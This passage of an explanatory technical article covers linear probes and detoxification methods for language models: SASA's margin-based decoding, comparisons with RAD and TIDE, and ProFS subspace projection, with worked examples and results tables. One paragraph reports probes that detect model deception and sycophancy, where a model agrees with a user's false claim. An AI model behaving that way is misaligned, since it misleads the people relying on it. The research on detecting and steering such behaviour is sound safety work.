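| Linear support vector machine | No model of probabilities; a hyperplane separates most examples | The width of the empty strip around the boundary, with a penalty for examples inside it or on the wrong side |

Logistic regression looks for a direction w and an offset c that minimise the sum, over all training examples, of

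log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + c)))

where y is 1 for favourable texts and −1 for unfavourable ones. The support vector machine minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w · x + c))

where Σ here means a sum over the examples and C sets how heavily errors count. Suppose y(w · x + c) is 3 for one text, which is well inside the correct region. Logistic regression gives it a small penalty of 0.05, and the support vector machine gives it none. For a text on the wrong side at −1, the penalties are 1.31 and 2. The final position of the support vector machine's boundary therefore depends only on difficult examples, whereas every comment affects the averages and the covariance in the Gaussian rule. Logistic regression also adjusts c to the class sizes in its training data, so it needs no separate correction for them.

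Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that logistic regression and the Gaussian rule give the same direction if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. With fewer examples than dimensions, a hyperplane can often separate the training data perfectly. Logistic regression then tends towards the support vector machine's direction, unless a penalty limits the length of w.

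Adjusting for covariance can make a direction much better at separating real embeddings. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Directions that partly adjusted for covariance scored 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But when they added the directions to the models' internal vectors to change behaviour, directions closer to the difference of means worked better.

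Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found a much smaller gain in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, a study of harmful prompts. On a Llama model, the discriminant direction had an F1 score of 86.3 and the difference of means 85.8. F1 is scored out of 100 here and falls with both false alarms and misses. Their system passes the scores from every layer to a second small classifier, which could make up for a poorer direction, and even random directions reached 77.2.

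No method is best for every kind of behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression with the difference of means in one Llama model. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but the difference of means was better at steering them. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, and Bajwa and Poesio attribute this partly to the data.

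Flat boundaries may also miss part of the signal. *AlignTree* (2025) uses support vector machines to detect signs of harmful prompts that do not lie along a single direction. It trains one for each layer at each of eight token positions and converts their outputs to probabilities. Whether the extra complexity is worthwhile depends on the task. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that logistic regression with a penalty on w detected false statements by models with an AUROC of 0.952, matching or beating twelve alternative designs.

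### Estimating the covariance

The Gaussian rule needs the inverse of Σ, which is hard to estimate in a large space. An embedding in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 4,096 coordinates, so Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Two million comments are plenty to estimate them, but many studies have only a few hundred or a few thousand examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has zero variance in some directions and therefore no inverse.

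The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

new Σ = (1 − α)Σ + αvI

Here v is the average variance per coordinate, I is the identity matrix and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the shrinkage. At α = 1 the rule becomes the difference of means, so varying α produces a range of boundaries between the two methods.

Mohammad and Bayazıt found that shrinkage mattered far more than the choice between the methods. Without it, the F1 score on the Llama model fell from 86.3 to 61.3. Ignoring correlations between coordinates and keeping only their variances gave 85.2, so most of the benefit came from avoiding an unstable inverse.

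Shrinkage can change the classification of borderline texts. In the two-dimensional example, adding 0.2 to both variances changes w to about (0.45, 1.43) and raises the score of x from −0.2 to 0.05, so the text becomes favourable although no label has changed.

### Choosing a layer

A researcher also has to choose which layer's vectors to use. SASA uses those at the end of the network. A common alternative is to train a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on texts it wasn't trained on. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) does this for four models, using logistic regression probes on social media posts, and the probes score higher at deeper layers. On one of its two datasets, even the best layer's probe missed posts about self-harm that used metaphors, referred to pop culture or discussed legal cases and news.

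The choice of layer may not matter much once the early layers are excluded. Sadeghi and Becker tried ten depths. An eighth of the way through the network, AUROC for truthfulness and sentiment was between 0.82 and 0.92. From three eighths onwards, it varied by at most 0.04 for any one model and property. Mohammad and Bayazıt avoid the choice by using all the layers. On the Llama model, this gave an F1 of 86.3, compared with 85.5 for the best single layer and 80.4 for the first ten layers alone.

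But a boundary from one layer may not work in another. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained toxicity probes at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared their directions. Most pairs of layers had directions more than 60 degrees apart (a cosine below 0.5). Neighbouring layers were moderately similar, and the last layers were more alike than the early ones. Atil and colleagues conclude that the toxicity direction rotates as text passes through the network. However, a probe's direction depends on the covariance as well as the difference between the class averages, so it could change between layers even if that difference stayed the same.

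*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) gives evidence of more continuity between layers. Some of its toxic directions were almost identical in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 and Qwen3. When the researchers added a direction from a middle layer at early or late layers, it could also turn the tokens associated with a vector from non-toxic to toxic. Other directions were less similar across layers, and the paper concludes that toxicity occupies a subspace of several shared directions. These findings can be compatible with those of Atil and colleagues, because a direction may push a model towards toxicity at a layer where it is not the best one for sorting text. For sorting, it is safer to fit a separate boundary at each layer used.

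### The last token or an average

SASA uses only the last token's vector. A researcher can instead average the vectors of all the tokens, or score each token and combine the scores.

Atil and colleagues found that toxicity probes on the last token consistently did better than probes on averaged vectors, and they think averaging suppresses useful information. Mohammad and Bayazıt classified harmful and harmless prompts with an F1 of 86.3 from the last token, 84.1 from the average and 80.6 from the first token. The difference was smaller in Sadeghi and Becker's tests, where averaging slightly lowered the scores for truthfulness and slightly raised them for sentiment, though the increases were not statistically significant. Averaging may not have lowered the sentiment scores because a review expresses its sentiment throughout the text.

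Averaging also requires choosing which tokens to include. Bajwa and Poesio removed the formatting markers from one of their datasets, where they made up 53% of the tokens, because the markers were identical in both classes and diluted the average.

The last token is less reliable when a system judges a text repeatedly as it grows. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks harmfulness probes while models reason step by step, and finds that averages and maximums over the tokens are stable, unlike readings from the last token. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), designed to catch harmful output as a model writes it, averages the scores of several consecutive tokens so that one odd token cannot cause a whole text to be flagged. SASA is vulnerable to this problem because it reads a new last token at every step.

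### Adding toxic text to a model's training data

Whichever layer and token a classifier uses, it can only exploit the separation the model has already learned. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a model separates toxic text better if it is trained on more of it. Developers often filter such text out of training data, as the makers of C4 did with a blocklist. Li and colleagues suspected that when a concept is rare in the training data, its direction in the model overlaps with those of unrelated concepts.

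They first tested this idea on a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. For each pattern, they measured the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other pattern's. As they added data for the rare patterns, the overlap for those patterns fell sharply and approached the average for the common ones.

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version received the same amount of text from C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, in proportions from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. The training data totalled between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

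To measure separation, they took 8,960 texts from ToxiGen with human toxicity ratings and trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the text. They trained the probes on four fifths of the texts and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy was higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none (p = 0.0002), but only by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. The change in the number of heads with unusually high accuracy mattered more, because their later steering method changes only the best heads.

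They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 were toxic for the model trained on C4 alone, and about 11 for the model also trained on 4chan. The second list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews". The direction may therefore reflect which groups 4chan users attack as well as how abusive a text is.

Li and colleagues next tested whether the added toxic data made the model easier to detoxify later. They shifted the vectors of 30 attention heads along their toxicity directions while the model wrote, at three strengths. They also tried instructing the model to avoid toxic content, and training it further on preferred and rejected responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained with 10% toxic data. Toxicity is the Perspective API score on a scale of 0 to 100. Loss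 measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a high value means the treatment has damaged the model.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
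| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was the less toxic of the two. DPO does not use a toxicity direction, so the benefit is not limited to linear steering.

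The advantage of the model trained on toxic data looks somewhat larger than it is in the rows for steering, because steering of the same strength damaged that model more. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, a perplexity of about 25, compared with 14 before steering. It is fairer to compare settings with similar losses, such as medium steering of this model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88). At those settings, the model trained on toxic data was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). With weak steering, it was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and its loss was lower.

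After steering, toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest with 10% toxic data. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues describe 10% as the best proportion only for models and datasets of this size, and advise developers to find their own by experiment.

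## Choosing the next word by its distance from the boundary

SASA uses the boundary while the model is writing. Before each new token, it checks where the text would be in the embedding space with each likely candidate added. It then raises the probability of the candidates that would move the text further towards the non-toxic side, without changing the model's weights.

### One step of SASA

Ko and colleagues repeat the following steps for every token:

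1. The model computes its logits, and top-p sampling keeps a short list of candidates.
2. SASA appends each candidate to the text so far and runs the model on the result to get a context embedding.
3. It computes the margin of each embedding, which is the signed distance from the boundary.
4. It applies softmax to the margins. The results, called π_m, are positive and add up to 1, and a candidate's π_m is high if its margin is high compared with the others.
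5. It multiplies each π_m by a strength β and adds the result to the candidate's logit. The model draws the next token from the new probabilities.

Softmax turns this addition to the logit into a multiplication of the probability, so the new probability of candidate i is

p(i) = π_ref(i) · exp(β π_m(i)) / Z

where π_ref is the original probability and Z is the sum that makes the new probabilities total 1.

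Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and β is 5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Margin | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| π_m | 0.604 | 0.366 | 0.030 |
| exp(5π_m) | 20.5 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Original probability × exp(5π_m) | 12.28 | 2.31 | 0.03 |
| New probability | 0.840 | 0.158 | 0.002 |

The π_m values are close to the original probabilities only by coincidence. Candidate C, on the toxic side, becomes about 13 times less likely. B's probability also falls by more than half, even though B is on the non-toxic side, because A has a higher margin.

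Ko and colleagues give a real example with a hostile prompt that ends in "I wish you". Top-p sampling kept 21 candidates for the next word, including "die" with a probability of 0.03. The text ending in "die" had the most negative margin, and SASA cut the word's probability to 0.003, so the model would still choose it about once in 330 attempts.

### The trade-off behind the formula

The formula is the solution to an optimisation problem. Ko and colleagues want a new distribution p that favours high margins but stays close to the model's original distribution, since that is what makes the text fluent. They therefore look for the p that maximises

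Σ p(i) π_m(i) − (1/β) Σ p(i) log(p(i)/π_ref(i))

The first sum is the average π_m of the chosen token. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if p equals π_ref and grows as the two become more different. A large β lowers the penalty on divergence, so the solution can move further from the original distribution.

The probabilities must also add up to 1. The standard way to include this condition is to add a term λ(Σ p(i) − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each p(i) to zero:

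π_m(i) − (1/β)(log(p(i)/π_ref(i)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for p(i) gives

p(i) = π_ref(i) · exp(β π_m(i)) · exp(βλ − 1)

The last factor is the same for every token, so it must be the 1/Z that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result is SASA's formula. The objective curves downwards everywhere, so this is its only maximum.

In the example, the original distribution scores 0.499 on this objective. Always choosing A scores 0.502, because the higher average π_m only slightly outweighs the divergence. SASA's distribution scores 0.537, the highest possible score.

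Reinforcement learning methods for training models, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), use the same trade-off. PPO changes the model's weights to improve the trade-off on average, whereas SASA solves it separately at each token. An operator can therefore control an attribute other than toxicity by fitting a new boundary, without retraining the model.

The proof does not show that the margin is a good measure of toxicity, because the derivation works for any set of scores, including random ones. It also applies to only one token at a time, so choosing the optimal token at each step may not produce the best sentence. For example, a harmless word can have a high margin and still lead to a point where every likely continuation is an insult.

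### What the rule can and cannot change

Ko and colleagues call the first sum the expected margin, but it is the expected value of π_m, which lies between 0 and 1 however large the margins are. The bonus therefore lies between 0 and β. It can change the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most e^β, which is about 148 when β is 5, so no candidate on the list becomes impossible. Using the raw margins instead of π_m would make candidate C's probability about one in 70 million.

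Because of the limit, SASA also hardly distinguishes bad candidates from much worse ones. If C's margin were −20 instead of −2, its new probability would fall only from 0.0024 to 0.0019.

Since SASA only compares margins with each other, it has no threshold for rejecting a text. Margins of −5, −5.5 and −8 would give the same probabilities as 1, 0.5 and −2, even though the first set would put all three candidates on the toxic side. This is a problem when a prompt leaves few polite options. In one of the failures that Ko and colleagues list, the prompt is a complaint about automated voices that "don't give a", and the model adds a swearword.

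Because the π_m values add up to 1, the bonus for each candidate also depends on how many good candidates there are. Suppose 20 candidates have equally good margins and one has a very bad margin. Each good candidate gets a π_m of about 0.05, and the bad one gets almost zero. With β = 10, the odds against the bad candidate rise by a factor of only 1.6. With β = 50 the factor is 12, and with β = 100 it is 148. This may be one reason the experiments use β values up to 500.

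The effect of a given β also depends on the model. If a model's embeddings were twice as large, all the margins would double and π_m would favour the best candidate more heavily. An operator therefore has to tune β for each model.

Strong steering can also change the choice between harmless words. In another example from Ko and colleagues, the candidates are "and", "even", "as", "so" and "which". The adjustment raises the probability of "even" from 0.04 to 0.99 and lowers that of "and" from 0.58 to almost zero. None of these words is toxic, and it is hard to see why "even" should be so much safer than "and". The boundary may reflect a real difference in the text that tends to follow each word, or a large β may just have amplified noise.

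Ko and colleagues also mention adjusting the probabilities only once every few tokens to save time. At the extreme, a system would check only finished sentences, but it would then need to keep several in memory to choose from.

### Reward-augmented decoding

Ko and colleagues mainly compare their method with reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which Deng and Raffel (2023) introduced in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*. RAD takes the language model's k most likely next tokens, with k set to 20 or 50, and appends each one to the text so far. A separate small model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, gives each extended text a reward between 0 and 1. RAD then adds β times the reward to the token's logit.

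RAD's formula is SASA's with the reward in place of π_m, as Ko and colleagues point out. They list RAD's optimality as unknown, but their proof covers it, because the reward is just another score.

Unlike SASA's scores, RAD's rewards do not have to add up to 1, so 20 good candidates can each get 0.95 while a bad one gets 0.05. With β = 10, the odds against the bad candidate rise by a factor of about 8,100, compared with 1.6 in the similar case for SASA. Comparing the two methods at the same β is therefore meaningless, and it is better to compare their toxicity at the same perplexity.

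Deng and Raffel trained the reward model on the same two million Jigsaw comments that Ko and colleagues used. They kept the ratings as numbers between 0 and 1, whereas SASA's boundary treats every rating above zero as toxic. They also trained the reward model to judge unfinished text. For a comment of l tokens with rating r̂, the training error is

Σ t (r_t − r̂)² / (l(l + 1)/2)

where r_t is the model's prediction after the first t tokens. In a three-token comment, the errors after one, two and three tokens have weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The reward model therefore learns to predict how a comment will turn out from its first few words. SASA's boundary comes from the embeddings of finished comments, but SASA applies it to sentences that have only just begun.

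### Toxicity and fluency compared with RAD

Ko and colleagues tested both methods on RealToxicityPrompts, using 10,000 non-toxic prompts and a "challenging" set of prompts that consistently lead models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write toxic text. They measured perplexity with a larger model from the same family.

On the challenging prompts, Llama-2-7b alone had an average maximum toxicity of 0.87 and a perplexity of 5.28. The table shows the results as β increased.

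| β | RAD: toxicity | RAD: perplexity | SASA: toxicity | SASA: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.843 | 5.33 | 0.829 | 5.72 |
| 50 | 0.757 | 5.59 | 0.624 | 6.75 |
| 100 | 0.684 | 5.92 | 0.528 | 7.03 |
| 300 | 0.550 | 6.86 | 0.442 | 7.17 |
| 500 | 0.481 | 7.33 | 0.426 | 7.20 |

With β = 500, SASA reached lower toxicity than RAD at a slightly lower perplexity. Ko and colleagues emphasise this result, but it holds only for strong steering. At a perplexity of about 5.7, toxicity was around 0.73 with RAD and 0.829 with SASA. RAD's toxicity was also slightly lower at a perplexity of 6.86. Even at SASA's best setting, 44.7% of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, down from 97.4%.

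The next table compares RAD at a strong setting (β = 500, or 300 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) with SASA at a roughly similar perplexity.

| Model and prompts | RAD: toxicity (perplexity) | SASA: toxicity (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 0.114 (10.05) | 0.191 (10.16) |
| Llama-2-7b, non-toxic | 0.143 (6.41) | 0.188 (7.01) |
| GPT-2 Large, challenging | 0.383 (10.26) | 0.545 (11.47) |
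| Llama-2-7b, challenging | 0.481 (7.33) | 0.426 (7.20) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, challenging | 0.408 (7.40) | 0.283 (7.39) |

RAD is better in the first three rows and SASA in the last two. SASA can reach lower toxicity than RAD in all of these tests if the operator accepts higher perplexity. For example, it reached 0.083 at a perplexity of 12.12 on non-toxic prompts with GPT-2 Large. But RAD's toxicity was still falling at β = 500, the highest value tested, so these results do not show how low it could go.

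SASA's advantage over RAD on the newer models has at least two possible explanations. Ko and colleagues suggest that better models have embedding spaces that separate toxic text more clearly, especially after training to follow instructions. SASA lowered toxicity by 68% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 0.727 to 0.234, and by 51% in Llama-2-7b. The other explanation is that RAD gets worse on these models. Its reward model shares a tokenizer with GPT-2 Large but not with Llama, and Deng and Raffel think this mismatch distorts the rewards. They recommend building the reward model from a small model in the same family as the large one. Testing RAD with a reward model built on a small Llama would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

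Ko and colleagues also list results for seven older methods on the non-toxic prompts, and SASA looks much better than most of them. But they copied the older methods' results from Deng and Raffel, where those methods started from a worse baseline. Unmodified GPT-2 Large had a toxicity of 0.384 and a perplexity of 11.31 in Deng and Raffel's set-up, compared with 0.327 and 6.62 in Ko and colleagues' own.

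Self-Debiasing is a fairer comparison because, like SASA, it needs no external reward model. It describes an unwanted behaviour to the model in a prompt and suppresses the words that the description makes more likely. On challenging prompts with GPT-2 Large, it reached a toxicity of 0.380 at a perplexity of 14.3. Ko and colleagues compare this with SASA's 0.267 at 15.4, but SASA's results on either side of 14.3 were 0.433 (perplexity 13.6) and 0.297 (15.2), so the two methods were about equal at that perplexity. SASA did better with stronger steering, because Self-Debiasing reached a similar toxicity, 0.263, only at a perplexity of 23.5.

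### Kinds of toxicity, and adding a word filter

Perspective also scores several kinds of toxic text separately. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b on the challenging prompts, with β = 500 for both methods.

| Kind of text | Llama-2 alone | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.929 | 0.392 | 0.380 |
| Insult | 0.760 | 0.224 | 0.181 |
| Threat | 0.308 | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Identity attack | 0.249 | 0.044 | 0.017 |

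SASA's advantage is proportionally largest for threats and identity attacks and almost disappears for profanity. Most of the toxicity that remains is therefore swearing, the easiest kind to catch with a word list.

Ko and colleagues tried adding a word filter that set the probability of 403 words to zero, using the public list used to filter web pages for C4. With β = 500, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.426 to 0.178 and the toxic rate from 0.447 to 0.080, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7.

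With weak steering (β = 10), adding the filter to SASA reduced toxicity only slightly, from 0.528 to 0.517, but roughly doubled perplexity, from 7.0 to 14.2. Some increase in perplexity is unavoidable on these prompts, however. If a hostile sentence is most likely to continue with a swearword, the model that measures perplexity will assign a lower probability to any polite continuation, even one that reads well.

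### Other prompts and the gender comparison

Ko and colleagues also used AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. SASA reduced Llama-2's average maximum toxicity from 0.468 to 0.142, and RAD reduced it to 0.264. These scores measure toxicity, not harmfulness, so polite instructions for committing a crime could still receive a low score.

Ko and colleagues took 776 prompts about American actresses and 776 about American actors from BOLD, a set of prompts for measuring bias in generated text. Llama-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 6.6% of the prompts about women and 3.1% of those about men. With SASA at β = 500, both figures fell to zero. With RAD, they fell to 0.3% for women and zero for men.

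Ko and colleagues conclude that both methods reduce the model's gender bias. The toxic rates support this, but they cannot show a difference between the groups once they reach zero. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.243 to 0.027 for women and from 0.213 to 0.023 for men. The absolute gap became much smaller, but the score was still about a sixth higher for women than for men, as before, so SASA seems to have reduced toxicity for both groups in about the same proportion. The test also cannot detect biases that involve no toxic language, such as writing about actresses' looks and actors' careers.

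### Running time and memory

| Model | Method | Hours | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Ordinary sampling | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | RAD | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | SASA | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7b | Ordinary sampling | 2.9 | 15.5 |
| Llama-2-7b | RAD | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama-2-7b | SASA | 3.1 | 17.3 |

SASA added 38% to the running time of GPT-2 Large and 7% to that of Llama-2-7b, while RAD took about twice as long as ordinary sampling or longer. But Ko and colleagues ran RAD without its main time-saving feature, which is to store the reward model's earlier calculations and process just the new token for each candidate. RAD can do this because its reward model processes text only from left to right.

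With this feature, Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD multiplies the amount of computation by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but by only 1.03 for a Llama model with 65 billion parameters. The reward model stays the same size, so its share of the computation shrinks as the main model grows. SASA doesn't have this advantage, because the main model itself has to embed every candidate. Ten candidates require about ten times the computation of ordinary sampling. Processing the candidates in parallel can avoid much of the resulting delay on a machine with spare capacity, but probably not on a busy server.

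Fitting the boundary is a separate step that is done once, and changing β does not require repeating it. Setting β to 0 restores ordinary sampling. Ko and colleagues found that the boundary's accuracy stopped improving at about 500,000 comments, a quarter of the number they used. IBM, where most of them work, has since added SASA to an open-source toolkit. The demonstration in IBM's *SASA* fits the boundary to only 100 comments to keep it quick, but that is far too few to estimate the covariance of GPT-2's 768-dimensional embeddings.

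### Tests at low temperature

SASA did much worse in a later test by other researchers. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) ran Ko and colleagues' code on GPT-2 Large with the challenging prompts, using a temperature of 0.1 and three continuations per prompt. The logits are divided by the temperature before softmax, so 0.1 makes every gap between them ten times larger and the most likely token far more dominant.

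| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 4.18 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.21 |

SASA had almost no effect. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that the distribution becomes so peaked that SASA's adjustments move little probability away from toxic tokens. Top-p sampling may be part of the reason. If the logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1, a temperature of 0.1 turns them into 20, 10, 0 and −10, which gives the first token a probability of more than 99.99%. Top-p sampling then keeps only that token, so SASA cannot shift probability to another, whatever the value of β. This would explain why doubling β made no difference. RAD, as Deng and Raffel designed it, considers a fixed number of candidates.

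If this explanation is right, the problem should be easy to fix by choosing the candidates before applying the temperature, or by always keeping at least five, as Schramowski and colleagues did in their filter. The result is consistent with Ko and colleagues' findings, which came from a setting with more varied output. But Saglam and Kalogerias note that chat systems commonly use low temperatures, so an operator should test SASA in a chat system before relying on it.

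Saglam and Kalogerias propose a method of their own, TIDE, which has no fixed boundary. It lets the model finish a continuation and scores it for toxicity. It then makes small random changes to the token embeddings of the prompt, generates and scores a new continuation for each change, and uses the differences in score to estimate which direction lowers toxicity:

g = (1/N) Σ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] Uᵢ / μ

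X holds the prompt's embeddings, Φ is the toxicity of the resulting continuation, Uᵢ is a random change, μ is its size and N is the number of changes (8 for GPT-2). TIDE moves the embeddings slightly in the direction opposite to g and repeats this until the toxicity score is below 0.5, which took about three rounds. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

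TIDE reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.156 and a toxic rate of 0.003, at a perplexity of 5.53. The toxic rate is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE uses Perspective scores during generation and stops only when the score is below the cut-off or it runs out of rounds. It is also slower, taking roughly 9 seconds compared with 1 second for RAD.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, by Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), aims to avoid steering text that doesn't need it. A linear classifier trained at each layer estimates the probability that a token's vector comes from toxic text, and that probability sets how strongly the vector is changed, so harmless text stays almost as it was. SASA makes no such adjustment, because it compares the candidates with each other even when all of them are harmless. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) shares SASA's aim of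 detoxifying a model without outside help, but relies on the model's ability to recognise toxic text and correct itself.

### Labels and scores from the same company

Most of the results for SASA share a weakness because Jigsaw ran the competition that supplied the comments defining the boundary and also makes the Perspective API, which scores the output. According to Jigsaw, the competition used about two million comments from the platform Civil Comments. People rated those comments, so SASA did not learn from Perspective's own scores. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that toxicity labels usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. A good Perspective score then shows that a method has learned Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, which may differ from readers'.

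The main danger is that SASA's boundary and Perspective could make the same errors. An early version of Perspective gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". If SASA's boundary had the same fault, SASA would make the model less likely to mention gay people, and the resulting drop in Perspective's scores would look like an improvement. Jigsaw ran the competition to reduce this kind of bias, so the comments may be less affected by it than older data, but tests with Perspective cannot show whether the boundary has this fault.

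The comparison between SASA and RAD is more trustworthy than the size of either method's improvement, because both were trained on the same comments and any advantage from the shared origin should help both. Checking the results with another classifier only partly solves the problem. Saglam and Kalogerias found that TIDE still reduced toxicity when they measured it with Detoxify, but Detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's competition data.

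Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels in new evaluations where possible. People could compare continuations from SASA and RAD without knowing which method produced each one, and they could still do this after Perspective closes.

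## Removing unfavourable directions from the network

SASA leaves a model's weights unchanged and changes only its choice of the next token. Other methods remove toxicity from the vectors the network computes with. These methods treat the unfavourable region as a subspace in the strict sense, spanned by a few directions that carry toxicity.

### Projecting out a subspace

Suppose that two directions in a three-dimensional space carry toxicity, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v₂ = (0, 0, 1). Both have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. If V is the matrix with these directions as its columns, this formula removes the subspace from a vector x:

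(I − VVᵀ)x

Vᵀx gives the dot product of x with each direction. Multiplying the result by V gives the part of x that lies in the subspace. For x = (2, 1, 3), the dot products are 2 and 3, so that part is 2v₁ + 3v₂ = (1.2, 1.6, 3). Subtracting it from x leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has a dot product of zero with both directions. This operation is an orthogonal projection.

With a boundary, text on the favourable side can stay unchanged, but someone has to decide which side is toxic and where to set the threshold. A projection needs neither decision because it removes the component along v₁ whatever its sign or size. It subtracts 2v₁ from x and would subtract −2v₁ from −x, so a text that is unusually polite along v₁ loses that component too.

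Projecting out a direction removes both positive and negative values along it, which can be useful when harmful text falls on both sides. Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content*, found a direction in a Gemma model along which text about identity theft had positive values and text about bomb-making had negative ones. A boundary across that direction would put the two kinds of text in opposite regions.

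### How ProFS finds toxic directions

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, Dey and colleagues, 2025) presents ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), a method that starts from 500 pairs of texts. The non-toxic text in each pair comes from Wikipedia. The toxic text has a similar opening, but a language model steered towards toxicity wrote the rest.

At each layer, ProFS computes an embedding for every text and subtracts the non-toxic embedding from the toxic one. The reasoning behind this step is a simple model of what the embeddings contain:

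toxic embedding = common words + topic + toxicity + noise

non-toxic embedding = common words + topic + noise

If both texts have the same topic, subtraction cancels the topic part. The common-word part does not cancel completely, because its size varies from text to text. It points along μ, the average of the non-toxic embeddings, and the tokens closest to μ are commas and words such as "and" and "the". ProFS therefore projects μ out of every difference. Without this step, the edited GPT-2 Medium had a lower toxicity than with the full method (9.9% versus 26.8%), but its perplexity was much higher (94.9 versus 32.5) and it wrote nonsense.

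ProFS then looks for the directions that the differences have in common, using singular value decomposition (SVD). The differences form the rows of a matrix T, and SVD writes this matrix as a product:

T = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the embedding space, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Σ here is a diagonal matrix of singular values, not a covariance matrix, and the singular values measure how far the differences extend along each direction. U records how each pair contributes. The first column of V is the direction v with the largest sum of (t · v)² over all the differences t. SVD is therefore very close to principal component analysis, but it does not subtract the average of the rows first.

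Suppose there are three differences, (4, 3), (8, 6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The first direction is (0.8, 0.6), and its dot products with the differences are 5, 10 and 0. Their squares add up to 125, so the singular value is √125, or about 11.2. The second direction is (−0.6, 0.8). Its dot products are 0, 0 and 1, so its singular value is 1. ProFS would keep the first direction and treat the second as noise.

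Uppaal and colleagues interpreted the directions in GPT-2 Medium by listing the tokens closest to each. The first two were close to swearwords and insults. The third was close to "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth to "nation" and "globalization", so subtraction had not removed every difference in topic. They selected two directions to remove from GPT-2 Medium and ten from larger models, some of which may also represent topics.

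### Editing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which adds a vector to the one passing through the layer. What it adds is a weighted sum of stored vectors:

output = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + m₃w₃ + …

The amounts m₁, m₂ and so on depend on the text, but the stored vectors w₁, w₂ and so on are fixed columns of a weight matrix W. ProFS replaces W with (I − VVᵀ)W, where V now contains only the chosen toxic directions. This removes those directions from every stored vector, so the feed-forward network can no longer add anything along them, whatever the text. The edit is made once and does not slow the model down. ProFS does not edit the attention heads, which can still add to the toxic directions.

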